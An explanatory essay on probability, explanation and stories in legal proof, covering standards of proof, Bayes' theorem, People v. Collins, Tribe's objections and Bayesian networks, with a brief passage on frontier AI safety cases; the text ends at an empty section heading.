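# Probability, explanation and stories in legal proof, and what they imply for judging AI safety arguments

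## What a fact-finder decides, and the ideas needed to compare theories of proof

Legal proof is how a court decides what happened when the parties disagree. The fact-finder, a judge or jury, hears witnesses, looks at documents and objects, and then accepts or rejects the disputed claims. Scholars disagree about what that last step consists of. Fact-finders may estimate how probable a claim is, compare rival explanations of the evidence, or build a story that fits one verdict better than another.

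An invented case illustrates the basic ideas. On a Friday night, a cash box disappeared from the locked office of a small theatre. Ten people had keys, and the lock was undamaged. A decorator had painted the door frame that evening, and the police found the same paint on the jacket sleeve of Dana, a stagehand with a key. An usher saw her in the corridor outside the office at about eleven. On Monday she repaid a £1,500 debt in cash. Dana says she went down the corridor to fetch a ladder, must have brushed against the frame, and had saved the money from her wages. Prosecutors have charged her with theft, and the theatre is suing her for the contents of the box.

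Lewis Ross points out in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (2024) that a court cannot conclude with "maybe". It must decide whether Dana goes to prison and whether she pays. To convict her of theft, on Ross's outline of the offence, the court must find both that she took the property and that she intended to. If she carried off the box believing it held stage props, she took the property but did not intend to.

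### The standards of proof

A standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be before the fact-finder may accept a claim. The theatre's suit is a civil case. English lawyers call the civil standard the balance of probabilities, and Americans call it the preponderance of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) confirms that preponderance is the usual standard in American civil litigation and that more demanding standards apply in exceptional cases. The New Jersey Courts' *Preponderance of the Evidence (short version)* (1998) requires a party to convince the jurors that the allegation is "more likely true than not true".

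Under *Burden of Proof*, a model instruction from the federal trial court for the District of Vermont, the party with the burden must present "the more convincing evidence" and must also show that each element of the claim is more likely than not. The first phrase suggests a contest between two sides and the second suggests a probability above one half, which is partly why lawyers can read the same standard differently. If the evidence is equally balanced, the party with the burden loses on that element.

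The House of Lords held in *In re B (Children)* (2008), a child protection case, that the seriousness of an allegation does not change the civil standard of proof, though the fact-finder may consider "inherent probabilities" when deciding where the truth lies. The theatre therefore does not face a higher standard just because theft is a serious charge, but the court may consider how rarely stagehands steal from their employers.

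The criminal standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt. English judges usually tell jurors instead that the prosecution must make them "sure" of guilt, the wording in the Judicial College's guide to directing juries, the *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024). Under the guide, if an advocate has mentioned reasonable doubt, the judge explains that it means the same thing. A defendant who has to prove something, such as insanity, need only show that it is more probable than not, so one jury may apply both standards in a single trial.

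American federal juries hear a longer version. *Reasonable Doubt—Defined*, the model instruction of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, defines proof beyond a reasonable doubt as proof that leaves jurors "firmly convinced" of guilt. It need not exclude all possible doubt. A reasonable doubt is based on reason and common sense rather than pure speculation, and it can arise from the evidence or from a lack of it. In *United States v. Dority*, the trial judge told jurors to acquit if they saw "a real possibility" that the defendant was not guilty. The opinion also restates the Supreme Court's rule from *In re Winship* (1970) that the government must prove every element of the offence to this standard.

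None of these criminal formulas contains a number.

### Prior odds, likelihood ratios and posterior odds

Legal probabilism is the view that probability theory is the best tool for analysing evidence and standards of proof. Its critics object that Dana either took the box or did not, so the probability that Dana took it can only be 1 or 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), most legal probabilists reply that by probability they mean a degree of belief based on the evidence, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1 for a person who does not know what happened.

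Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising such beliefs. Its odds form compares two hypotheses, H and H′, in the light of evidence E:

Pr(H | E) / Pr(H′ | E) = (Pr(E | H) / Pr(E | H′)) × (Pr(H) / Pr(H′))

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The upright bar means "given". The prior odds are how probable H is relative to H′ before the fact-finder considers the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if H is true, divided by its probability if H′ is true. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which are how probable H is relative to H′ afterwards.

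In the theatre case, let H be "Dana took the box" and H′ "one of the other nine key-holders took it". If nothing yet distinguishes the ten, the prior odds are 1 to 9, a probability of 0.1. Suppose that a thief leaving by that door would get paint on her sleeve nine times in ten, and that an innocent Dana would have had it there one time in a hundred. The likelihood ratio for the paint is then 0.9 divided by 0.01, or 90. Multiplying the prior odds by 90 gives posterior odds of 90 to 9, or 10 to 1, which is a probability of 10/11, about 0.91.

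That figure would satisfy a civil court that read its standard as "more than one half". It is much harder to say whether it should make a jury sure, since it leaves one chance in eleven that Dana is innocent. The result also depends heavily on the prior. With a hundred key-holders, the prior odds would be 1 to 99, and the same paint evidence would raise them to 90 to 99, slightly worse than even.

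The 0.01 is the probability of the paint if Dana is innocent, not the probability that she is innocent. People often confuse the two, a mistake called the prosecutor's fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a bloodstain that matches the defendant and would match 5% of unrelated people. If the prior probability that the defendant is the source was 1%, the match raises it to about 17%, not 95%, as someone committing the fallacy would conclude.

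Sometimes the evidence leaves the odds where they were. Sally Clark was an English mother whom a jury convicted of murdering her two infant sons, and whose conviction the Court of Appeal later reversed. A paediatrician had testified that two natural deaths in such a family had a probability of 1 in 73 million. But both boys would have died on either hypothesis, murder or natural causes, so the bare fact of two deaths has a likelihood ratio of 1. Everything then turns on the prior odds, that is, on how rare double natural deaths are beside double murders of infants, and the witness's figure covered only one side of that comparison. (He had also assumed, without good grounds, that the two deaths were independent.)

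The odds form compares H with H′, which need not cover every possibility. Odds of ten to one give a probability of 0.91 only if somebody with a key took the box. If a burglar could also have picked the lock without leaving a mark, and after all the evidence he is four times as likely to be the thief as the other nine key-holders together, the odds become 10 to 1 to 4. The probability that Dana did it then falls to 10/15, about 0.67, although she is still ten times as likely to be the thief as her nine colleagues together. An explanation that nobody in the proceedings has thought of, called an unconceived alternative, could lower the probability in the same way, but it would be missing from the calculation.

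### Inference to the best explanation

A fact-finder can also reason about Dana without any figures. One way is inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. For example, a mechanic who hears a noise thinks of two or three faults that might cause it, and settles on the one that also explains the oil on the floor.

The prosecution's scenario, its coherent account of events, is that Dana stayed late, let herself into the office, took the box, caught her sleeve on the frame as she left, and spent the money on her debt. That one act explains the paint, the usher's sighting and the cash. Dana's scenario explains them too, but it needs a separate source for the money and attributes the theft to an unknown colleague. People who compare explanations usually consider how much of the evidence each one covers, whether its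 parts fit together, how well it agrees with what they know of the world, and how many special assumptions it requires. On the facts so far, the prosecution is ahead. If the stage manager then testifies that he sent Dana for the ladder, and her bank records show months of small cash withdrawals, her scenario becomes much better and the prosecution's lead shrinks.

Choosing the best available explanation has a weakness, because even the best may be poor. If the police investigated only Dana, the court may be choosing between a thorough account of her guilt and a thin account of someone else's. Ranking explanations also doesn't settle how much better the best one must be. A narrow lead might be enough for the theatre's civil claim but would hardly be enough for a conviction. Relative plausibility, Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo's theory that legal proof compares the explanations offered by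 the parties, faces both problems. Its critics add that "better explanation" may just mean "more probable explanation".

### Three questions about reasoning with evidence

Much of the disagreement over proof comes from confusing three questions. The first is how people actually reason about evidence, which psychologists can answer with experiments. The second is what the law's rules are best read as requiring, which lawyers settle from statutes, judgments and jury instructions. The third is how people should assess evidence, regardless of what jurors do or what the rules say, which is a question for philosophy and statistics.

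The English word "sure" shows how far the answers can come apart. When a jury asked whether it needed "100% certainty", the trial judge answered that it did not, and the Court of Appeal approved, as the Judicial College records. That is the rule. Yet McKeown, Keane and Stares (2026), in *Are you sure?*, report a survey which points to a serious risk that jurors understand "sure" as "absolutely certain". The same trial judge had described a reasonable doubt as the sort that might affect jurors' minds in important matters of their own lives. The appeal judges found nothing wrong with that, while McKeown and colleagues found that the comparison confuses people and dilutes the standard. The example direction had not changed by December 2025. (The Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium* had a further update in March 2026.)

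Even if every juror understood the rule perfectly, it might not be a good rule. Ross treats a standard of proof as a balance between two mistakes, convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. A stricter standard reduces wrongful convictions but lets more guilty people go. The right balance depends on how bad each mistake is, and neither juror surveys nor case law can settle that.

Legal probabilism is especially prone to the confusion because its supporters use probability theory both to model trials and to improve them. An experiment in which jurors ignored prior probabilities would count against it as a description of how jurors reason, but not as advice on how they should. Conversely, a proof that Bayes' theorem is the only consistent way to revise beliefs would not establish that "sure" means 0.95 or any other number. In Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model, jurors build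 a causal story from the evidence and match it to a verdict. This is primarily a claim about how people reason, and it does not follow that they should reason this way. The questions are still related, because a method that no jury could carry out is of little use as a rule for juries.

### Single items and the whole case

Theories of proof also differ over whether a fact-finder assesses evidence piece by piece or as a whole. The fact-finder may give each piece a weight and then combine the weights, or may ask what would account for all the evidence together.

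The two methods can give different answers in the theatre case. Suppose an innocent Dana had one chance in ten of going down the corridor that night and, once there, one chance in ten of brushing the frame. Suppose also that the usher notices half the people who pass, for reasons unrelated to the paint. The thief had to use the corridor.

| Evidence | Probability if Dana took the box | Probability if another key-holder took it | Likelihood ratio |
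|---|---|---|---|
| Paint on her sleeve | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 |
| The usher's sighting | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Both together | 0.45 | 0.005 | 90 |

A juror who weighed the paint and the sighting separately and multiplied their likelihood ratios would get a combined ratio of 900 and posterior odds of 100 to 1. The correct odds are still 10 to 1, because the paint already places Dana in the corridor, whether guilty or innocent, and the sighting adds nothing. Probability theory gives this answer and does not require treating items of evidence as independent. But the calculation has to include the connections between items, and a real case may have a great many.

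Considering items of evidence one at a time can also mislead in the defendant's favour. Many people repay debts in cash, and stagehands have ordinary reasons to walk down corridors. A juror who set aside each item because it had some innocent explanation might be left with no evidence, even if those explanations were very unlikely to all be true.

Standard instructions require jurors to consider all the evidence. English jurors decide "after considering all of the evidence", and the Ninth Circuit uses nearly the same words, but neither instruction prescribes a method. The District of Vermont also instructs jurors to test each element of a claim separately against the civil standard. Jurors may therefore consider all the evidence together, but they must still answer a separate question about each element.

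### Safety cases

Engineers and regulators face a similar problem when they decide whether to allow a dangerous system into use. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to industries such as nuclear power and aviation and proposes it for the most capable AI systems. It divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). Typically the developer writes the safety case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator decides whether to go ahead. The system is presumed unsafe unless the argument convincingly shows otherwise, so the developer's burden is roughly like the prosecutor's in a criminal trial. In one illustration from the paper, the developer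 must show that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. The evidence includes tests in which the system failed to display dangerous capabilities. A reader might try to estimate the probability that the claim is true, or look for another explanation of the test results, such as that the tests were too weak to bring out what the system can do. Engineers call this kind of reason for doubt a defeater.

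## The case for judging proof by probability, from the 1970s debate onward

Legal probabilism became a serious position in the 1970s, when lawyers and statisticians debated what juries should do with statistical evidence. The debate followed a Los Angeles robbery trial in which a prosecutor had badly misused probability.

### People v. Collins

In June 1964, somebody pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in an alley and took her purse. She saw a young woman with blonde hair running away. A neighbour saw a white woman with a blonde ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a black man with a beard and a moustache. The police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins, a married couple who roughly fitted this description. The identification was weak, because Brooks could not identify Janet and had never seen Malcolm, and the neighbour had been unsure of Malcolm at a police line-up.

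The prosecutor called a mathematics instructor, who explained that the probability that several independent events all occur is the product of their separate probabilities. The prosecutor then suggested the probabilities himself: 1/10 for a partly yellow car, 1/4 for a man with a moustache, 1/10 for a woman with a ponytail, 1/3 for a woman with blonde hair, 1/10 for a black man with a beard, and 1/1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. Their product is 1 in 12 million. He asked the jury to infer that this was the chance the Collinses were innocent, and the jury convicted them.

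Malcolm appealed, and the Supreme Court of California reversed his conviction. Justice Sullivan (1968), in *People v. Collins*, objected that nobody had offered evidence for any of the six figures, and that the features were not independent, since many men with beards also have moustaches. The witnesses might have been mistaken, or the driver might have worn a false beard. Even a correct figure would only have measured how rare such couples are. If 12 million couples might have been in the area, the prosecutor's number implied about a 41% chance that at least one more couple fitted the description.

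The prosecutor had also committed the prosecutor's fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this using his figure of 1 in 12 million and an assumed prior probability of 1 in 6 million that the couple was guilty. With those numbers, the match raises the odds of guilt only to about 2 to 1.

Sullivan nevertheless saw "no inherent incompatibility between the disciplines of law and mathematics", which left room for better uses of mathematics in court. The statisticians Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and evidence*, credit the case with starting the modern interest in how courts should interpret probabilities.

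### Finkelstein and Fairley's palm print

Michael Finkelstein, a lawyer, and William Fairley, a statistician, made the best-known proposal in *A Bayesian Approach to Identification Evidence* (1970). In their invented case, the police find a woman's body in a ditch. She had quarrelled violently with her boyfriend the night before, and he had hit her on other occasions. The knife that killed her has a palm print like his on it, and an expert testifies that no more than one person in a thousand has such a print.

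That figure is hard to use on its own, because in a city with 100,000 possible suspects, about a hundred people would have a matching print. Finkelstein and Fairley therefore wanted an expert to show jurors how the print should change their existing beliefs. Each juror would first use the other evidence, such as the quarrel, to estimate a prior probability that the boyfriend had used the knife to kill. The expert would then display a row of a table, and the juror would find the posterior probability listed under their own prior.

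They made two simplifying assumptions. If the boyfriend was the killer, he certainly left a matching print, and if he was not, a match could only be a coincidence. With p for the prior and f for the frequency of the print, Bayes' theorem then gives:

posterior = p / (p + f × (1 − p))

| Frequency of the print | Prior 0.01 | Prior 0.25 | Prior 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.857 |
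| 1 in 10 | 0.092 | 0.769 | 0.968 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.910 | 0.997 | 0.9997 |

A juror who put the probability that the boyfriend was the killer at 0.25 would raise it to 0.997 on learning of the print. If half the population had such prints, the same juror would raise it only to 0.4. Finkelstein and Fairley tried the method informally on a group of people, and most would have reached higher probabilities with it than they did unaided. Finkelstein and Fairley therefore expected jurors to undervalue a statistic without help.

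Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor who had drafted much of the *Collins* opinion as a law clerk, thought courts should not adopt Bayes' theorem as a procedure. But in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) he rejected the old argument that probabilities apply only to future events, and he accepted that a statistic about many cases can guide a person's belief about one.

Tribe both doubted the value of statistics as evidence and objected to them on policy grounds. He argued that the method would produce less accurate verdicts, and that it would damage the criminal trial even if the verdicts were accurate. Koehler, in *The Probity/Policy Distinction in the Statistical Evidence Debate*, complains that people in this debate often don't make clear which of these objections they are making.

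### The jury's starting number

Tribe doubted that jurors could supply the prior. Few people have practice putting numbers on their beliefs, and a juror might settle on 0.33 rather than 0.43 by pure chance. One juror might say 0.5 because she had no information, and another because he had narrowed the suspects to two.

The prior might also already reflect the print. The police may have charged the boyfriend because his palm matched, so a juror who takes the charge as a sign of guilt and then consults the table counts the print twice. Pieces of evidence can also interact in ways that are easy to miss. Tribe imagined a fifteen-minute robbery committed sometime between 3:00 and 3:30 in the morning. One witness saw the accused in a car half a mile away at 3:10, and another saw him there at 3:20. Each sighting alone is suspicious, since it puts him near the scene. Together they clear him, because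 they leave no fifteen-minute gap in which he could have committed the robbery.

He also worried about the presumption of innocence, because a juror who must estimate the probability of guilt before hearing the defence cannot at the same time suspend judgment.

Finkelstein and Fairley's design addresses the first of these difficulties, because jurors see a whole row of the table and so can see how much the choice of prior matters. With the rarest print, every prior from 0.25 upwards gives a probability of at least 0.997, so choosing 0.33 or 0.43 makes no practical difference. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis. The Encyclopedia applies one to *State v. Boyd* (1983), a Minnesota paternity case in which about one unrelated man in 1,121 would have had the right genes. Any prior above roughly 0.008 gives a probability of paternity of at least 0.9. According to *Probabilities and Proof*,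 an article on blood testing, the dispute first became practical on a large scale in paternity suits, because the accepted way of interpreting the tests already used Bayes' theorem.

A sensitivity analysis helps most when the statistic is very strong. It helps less with the paint on Dana's sleeve, because the choice between ten key-holders and a hundred was enough to decide the theatre's claim. Showing a juror a table of results also doesn't prevent double counting, which happens before the juror looks at the table.

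### Evidence that is hard to quantify

Tribe's most damaging criticism was that Finkelstein and Fairley's palm-print example left out two possibilities. A man who plans to kill with a knife may wear gloves or wipe the handle afterwards, so a guilty boyfriend might not leave a print. An innocent boyfriend's print could also be on the knife without any coincidence, because the real killer might have framed him by leaving the boyfriend's own knife at the scene. Tribe suspected that Finkelstein and Fairley had ignored these possibilities because the formula was easier to use without them.

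He put them back. Let g be the probability that a guilty boyfriend leaves no matching print, and F the probability that somebody frames an innocent one. The likelihood ratio for the print is then:

(1 − g) / ((1 − g) × f + F)

If g and F are both 0.1 and one person in a thousand has the print, the likelihood ratio falls from 1,000 to about 9. A prior of 0.25 then gives a posterior of 0.75, compared with 0.997 in the published table. Even if only one person in a billion had the print, the ratio could not exceed 9, because of the chance of a frame-up.

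One in ten is a high estimate for framing. If the figure were one in a thousand, the posterior would return to 0.99. But the result depends heavily on this figure, and nobody in the case has any evidence about it. Jurors given the 0.997 and warned to bear framing in mind would have to combine an impressive number with a vague possibility, which is the difficulty the method was supposed to remove. Tribe concluded that putting numbers on only part of the evidence might cause more mistakes than using no numbers at all.

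He expected something similar to happen with the elements of the offence. The 0.997 concerns who used the knife and has no bearing on whether the killer intended or planned to cause death, but jurors would keep looking back at the number on the board.

Finkelstein and Fairley had argued that a statistic is more likely to mislead jurors when it is presented without Bayes' theorem. An expert who testifies only to "one in a thousand" may impress a jury far too much, whereas the theorem would show that the same print proves little if the rest of the case is weak enough. The two sides also partly disagreed about psychology, since Tribe expected jurors to give numbers too much weight and Finkelstein and Fairley expected them to give numbers too little. When Thompson and Schumann (1987) took up the question, legal writers were still divided, and no study had directly examined how people evaluate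 such frequencies. Most American jurisdictions admitted the statistics anyway, assuming they would not mislead jurors.

### A stated risk of convicting the innocent

Suppose a jury puts the probability of guilt at 0.95 and convicts. In Tribe's view, the jurors are then telling the defendant that they accept a one in twenty chance that he is innocent. Tribe suspected that this was immoral in itself, but he rested his argument on the more modest claim that a legal system does better not to proclaim it.

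Everyone knows that juries sometimes convict innocent people. Tribe saw a great difference between tolerating those mistakes while each jury tries to avoid them and instructing juries to aim for an error rate of one in a hundred. He read "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a deliberate compromise. Courts cannot insist on absolute certainty, but they decline to say how much less is enough because a precise answer would weaken the public commitment to protecting the accused.

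Finkelstein and Fairley's interpretation of degrees of belief suggests a reply. They wrote that a probability of one half for a defendant's guilt means that juries would be right about half the time if they convicted whenever the evidence produced that degree of belief. If so, every standard of proof has an error rate, whether or not a judge mentions it. Tribe answered that confidence and accuracy are less closely connected than this, because the connection depends on how easily either side can make a false claim convincing. He was right, but his point is not very reassuring, since it means that juries that feel 99% sure may be wrong more than one time in a hundred.

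### The trial as a public act

Tribe also regarded a trial as a ritual through which a community settles its conflicts, and he thought ordinary people should be able to follow the reasons for a verdict. He feared that jurors guided by formulas would see their work as mechanical and stop applying their own intuition and sense of the community's values. He even found some wisdom in trial by battle, which at least reflected what people of the time believed.

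Finkelstein and Fairley acknowledged that their results might surprise jurors, but said that the stronger inference was "no more than the evidence deserves" if the jurors had estimated their suspicions correctly.

Tribe gave an example of such a surprise. A juror begins with a 1% suspicion and then hears three unrelated items of evidence, each of which would raise it to 10% on its own. Together they raise it to 93%. (Each has a likelihood ratio of 11, so the odds go from 1 to 99 up to about 13 to 1.) Tribe saw such counterintuitive results as a threat to public confidence in the courts. But the example can equally support the case for using probability. If the three items justify 93% and unaided jurors would stop at 30%, those jurors would let guilty people go. When the evidence favours the defendant, jurors who adjust too little may also remain too suspicious of an innocent person.

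### Probability as a tool of analysis

Modern defenders of probability often ask for less than Finkelstein and Fairley did. After the Court of Appeal criticised probabilistic reasoning in a family case, the mathematician Ian Hunt and the English judge Mr Justice Mostyn argued that the laws of probability help fact-finders stay coherent and avoid contradictions that could lead to injustice (Hunt and Mostyn, 2019). They do not claim that a Bayesian approach is necessary or sufficient for good fact-finding.

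Beliefs are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability. No claim has a probability below 0, a logical truth has a probability of 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the probability that either is true is the sum of their probabilities. Tribe himself used the work of the statistician Leonard Savage to explain what these numbers mean. A person is "four-fifths certain" of a claim if he is equally willing to bet on it or on drawing a card marked "True" from a box where 80 of the 100 cards are marked that way.

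A juror whose probabilities are incoherent can lose money on bets whatever the facts turn out to be. Suppose he is 70% confident that Dana took the cash box and 50% confident that a colleague took it instead. Given those beliefs, he should be willing to pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if Dana is the thief, and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if the colleague is. If he buys both, he spends £1.20 and gets back at most £1. The bets reveal a fault in his beliefs, even though few jurors bet on their verdicts. Someone who reasons in words rather than numbers can hold the same contradictory beliefs without noticing.

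A juror who is convinced from the start that all stagehands steal may be perfectly coherent, which is one reason Hunt and Mostyn do not think coherence is sufficient.

Probabilists also value having to state uncertainty openly, and they can give a range where the evidence doesn't support an exact figure. Rafal Urbaniak and Marcello Di Bello's survey in the Encyclopedia separates three levels of hypothesis that people easily confuse. The source hypothesis might be that the boyfriend's palm left the print, the activity hypothesis that he stabbed the woman, and the offence hypothesis that he murdered her. The frequency of the print bears directly on the source hypothesis. The possibility of gloves or a frame-up affects the step from source to activity, and his intention affects the step from activity to offence.

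Seen this way, Tribe had found missing steps in a probabilistic argument and used Bayes' theorem to show how much they mattered. He reports that Howard Raiffa, an authority on decision theory, pointed this out to him. Tribe agreed that mathematics was useful for locating the distortion, and repeated that he objected only to its formal use at trial. His view on that point is close to that of modern probabilists. Analysts now often use a Bayesian network for cases with many linked items of evidence, because the diagram makes missing steps easier to spot.

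### Standards of proof as thresholds

Many legal probabilists also read a standard of proof as a threshold, a probability that the claim must exceed. In *Legal Probabilism: A Qualified Defence* (2019), Hedden and Colyvan defend the thesis that legal standards are best understood in probabilistic terms. They answer a variety of objections and try to identify its most plausible forms. (Some probabilists set the standard by a likelihood ratio instead.)

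The threshold idea has an attractive derivation, which John Kaplan (1968) and Alan Cullison (1969) worked out from decision theory. A criminal court can convict or acquit, and the defendant is guilty or innocent, so there are four possible outcomes. The court should convict when conviction has the higher expected value. If the harm of each mistake is how much worse it is than the correct verdict would have been, the court should convict when the probability of guilt is above:

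harm of convicting an innocent person / (harm of convicting an innocent person + harm of acquitting a guilty one)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which fits the usual civil standard. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 0.91. This is also the probability of Dana's guilt given the paint evidence, so a court with those values would have no preference between convicting and acquitting her. If a wrongful conviction is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.99.

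This single idea explains why the civil and criminal standards differ, and it gives a formula for the balance Ross describes between two mistakes. Justice Harlan, drawing on Kaplan, took a similar view in his separate opinion in *In re Winship* (1970). Probabilists can also challenge their opponents to explain what makes a doubt reasonable, if not the chance that the accusation is wrong.

Tribe replied that the harm of a mistake depends on how it came about. Lynching an innocent man is far worse than convicting him by mistake after a fair trial. A mistaken conviction is also less bad when the evidence seemed overwhelming than when the jury thought the man only slightly more likely guilty than not. So the harm varies with the probability of guilt, and there may be no single threshold for conviction. A probabilist can account for this, but not with the simple formula.

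A different problem arises when a claim passes the threshold on statistics alone. In Tribe's version of a well-known example, the driver of a blue bus negligently injures a pedestrian, who can prove only that the defendant company runs four-fifths of the blue buses in town. A threshold of one half seems to require a verdict against the company. Tribe thought the pedestrian should normally lose. He argued that if she doesn't explain why she has no better evidence, its absence is itself a reason for doubt and may bring the probability below one half. He also objected on policy grounds that, if the statistic were enough, the company would have to pay for every unexplained blue-bus accident, however carefully its drivers drove.

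Probabilists can accept the reasoning about missing evidence without giving up their view. The argument from policy is harder for them to accept, because it would apply even if the probability stayed at 0.8. Urbaniak and Di Bello describe such cases as a key challenge to legal probabilism. They suggest at least that a high probability may not always be enough for a verdict.

### Which of Tribe's objections still have force

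The objection that some evidence is hard to quantify has lost the least force. Experts can now report that a coincidental DNA match has a probability of one in 100 million or lower, which makes the palm print look weak by comparison. But if laboratory mix-ups were to produce a false match once in 10,000 tests, the likelihood ratio could not be much above 10,000, however rare the profile is. Probability theory shows how to account for mix-ups but cannot supply their rate, and a jury that hears only the probability of a coincidental match will probably overestimate the strength of the evidence.

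The objection about the starting number is weaker now that a range of priors can replace a single figure. Singling out Bayes' theorem is also partly unfair, because jurors who reason in words have starting assumptions too, and nobody can inspect them. But when reasonable priors lead to posteriors on both sides of the standard of proof, the analysis doesn't settle the verdict.

Tribe's policy arguments apply to announcing numbers in court, and they would matter a great deal if a judge proposed to tell jurors that "sure" means a probability of 0.95. They have little force against a lawyer or scholar who uses probability to check an argument for mistakes. Even in court, Tribe thought numbers did less harm when the defendant wanted them. If a prosecution expert testified that a trace had "almost certainly" come from the accused, Tribe would have let the defence ask for the numbers, to show how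 many other people could have left the trace.

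## Bayesian networks of whole cases, and how courts have received them

Finkelstein and Fairley's table deals with one statistic and one hypothesis. A real case has many items of evidence, some of which depend on others, and the calculations soon become too long to do by hand. A computer can do them using a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables and their dependencies with probabilities attached. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea of using such networks for legal evidence began to gain support in the late 1980s.

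### How to build a network

A variant of the theatre case replaces the paint and the usher with two witnesses. A barman says he saw Dana leave with a metal box under her arm, and a cloakroom attendant says the same. The police then learn that the two talked about that evening before they gave their statements.

The builder first chooses the variables and lists the possible states of each. This case needs three variables, each either true or false: Dana took the box, the barman reports seeing her with it, and the attendant reports seeing her with it.

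The next step is to draw an arrow from each variable to any other that it directly influences, usually from a cause to its effect. No path along the arrows may return to its starting point. Whether Dana took the box influences what both witnesses report, so an arrow runs from the theft to each report. A third arrow runs from the barman's report to the attendant's because of the conversation. Leaving an arrow out is also an assumption. Without the third arrow, the network would imply that once we knew whether Dana was the thief, the barman's report would not help us predict the attendant's.

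The builder then fills in a probability table for each variable. A variable with no arrows pointing to it needs only a prior probability. With ten key-holders, the prior for Dana's guilt is 0.1. Every other variable needs a probability for each combination of values of the variables that influence it. Suppose the barman would report the box with probability 0.6 if Dana took it, and 0.06 if she did not, since he might mistake something else for it. The attendant's eyesight and memory are as good as his, but after their conversation there is an 80% chance that she repeats what he says and a 20% chance that she reports what she saw herself. If Dana is guilty and the barman reports the box, the probability that the attendant also reports it is therefore 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.92. The other rows are calculated in the same way.

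| Did Dana take the box? | Does the barman report it? | Probability that the attendant reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.92 |
| Yes | No | 0.12 |
| No | Yes | 0.812 |
| No | No | 0.012 |

Finally, the user enters the evidence by setting both reports to "true", and the software computes the posterior. Only two possibilities fit the evidence. The probability that Dana is guilty and both witnesses report the box is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.92, or 0.0552. The probability that she is innocent and both report it is 0.9 × 0.06 × 0.812, or about 0.0438. Dividing the first figure by the sum of the two gives a posterior probability of guilt of about 0.56.

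### How much the conversation matters

Each witness's evidence alone has a likelihood ratio of 10. Multiplying the two ratios as if the witnesses were independent gives 100, almost nine times the correct combined ratio of about 11.3. It would also put the probability of guilt at 0.92. When the dependence is taken into account, the barman's evidence alone raises the probability to 0.53, and the attendant's agreement adds three percentage points.

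Examining the witnesses one at a time would not reveal this mistake, because the attendant is still ten times as likely to report the box if Dana is guilty as if she is innocent. The dependence matters only when the two reports are combined, and it matters less when they conflict. If the barman had said he saw no box and the attendant had said she did see it, she would plainly not be repeating him, and her statement would keep its full likelihood ratio of 10.

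The same problem arises with machines. In an example the Encyclopedia takes from Norman Fenton and Martin Neil, two security cameras point at the same spot and both record somebody who looks like the defendant. If the first camera filmed a lookalike, the second very probably filmed the same person, so the second recording adds little evidence.

With three variables, a person could do the calculation by hand. Twenty true-or-false variables have more than a million possible combinations. But if no variable in the network has more than three arrows pointing to it, the tables need at most 160 probabilities, and the software calculates all the others from those.

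### Networks of real cases

Joseph Kadane and David Schum were among the first to try to model an entire criminal case with probabilistic graphs. They chose the trial of Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, two anarchists whom Massachusetts executed in 1927 for a 1920 robbery and double murder. Historians had argued about the verdict for decades.

Two analysts starting such a project from scratch might build quite different models. *A General Structure for Legal Arguments About Evidence Using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and Lagnado, 2012) therefore proposes a common structure, built from small reusable patterns called idioms. The simplest idiom is an arrow from a hypothesis to a piece of evidence. Another adds a variable for accuracy, so that a positive alcohol test depends both on how much the driver drank and on whether the device and the police officer were reliable. A third deals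 with dependent evidence, as in the camera example. Other researchers have added an idiom for whole scenarios. Analysts can also group parts of a large network into smaller networks, which makes it easier to specify and read.

Fenton and Neil also built a network for the Sally Clark case. In it, the cause of each boy's death influences whether doctors find bruising or signs of disease, and the cause of the first death influences the cause of the second. The Encyclopedia reports that the probability of Clark's guilt starts at 0.08 and rises to 0.70 given the trial evidence that both boys had bruises and neither showed signs of disease. Evidence that one boy had been ill came to light later, and with that change the probability falls below 0.005.

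The network clearly shows how much depended on a single medical finding. But the 0.70 is only as reliable as the prior of 0.08 it started from. Elsewhere the Encyclopedia roughly compares how often mothers kill two babies with how often two babies die naturally, and gets prior odds of guilt of 0.73 to 1, a probability of about 0.42 if those are the only possibilities. The trial evidence in Fenton and Neil's network multiplies the odds of guilt by about 27, which would raise this rougher prior to about 0.95. The two analyses define their hypotheses slightly differently, so the comparison is loose, but many people would acquit at 0.70 and some would convict at 0.95.

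*Events and identity in probabilistic models of legal evidence* distinguishes inferences about what happened, which show why certain actions amount to a crime, from inferences about who did it. In real cases the two kinds reinforce each other, which is hard to represent in a network. The prosecution and the defence may also describe events in such different terms that one network cannot represent both accounts. Neil, Fenton and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling competing legal arguments using Bayesian model comparison and averaging*, instead build a separate model for each side and compare them. The Dutch mathematician Ronald Meester, who gives expert evidence on probability, objects that the analyst must also choose a prior for each model (*The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, 2019).

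### Where the table entries come from

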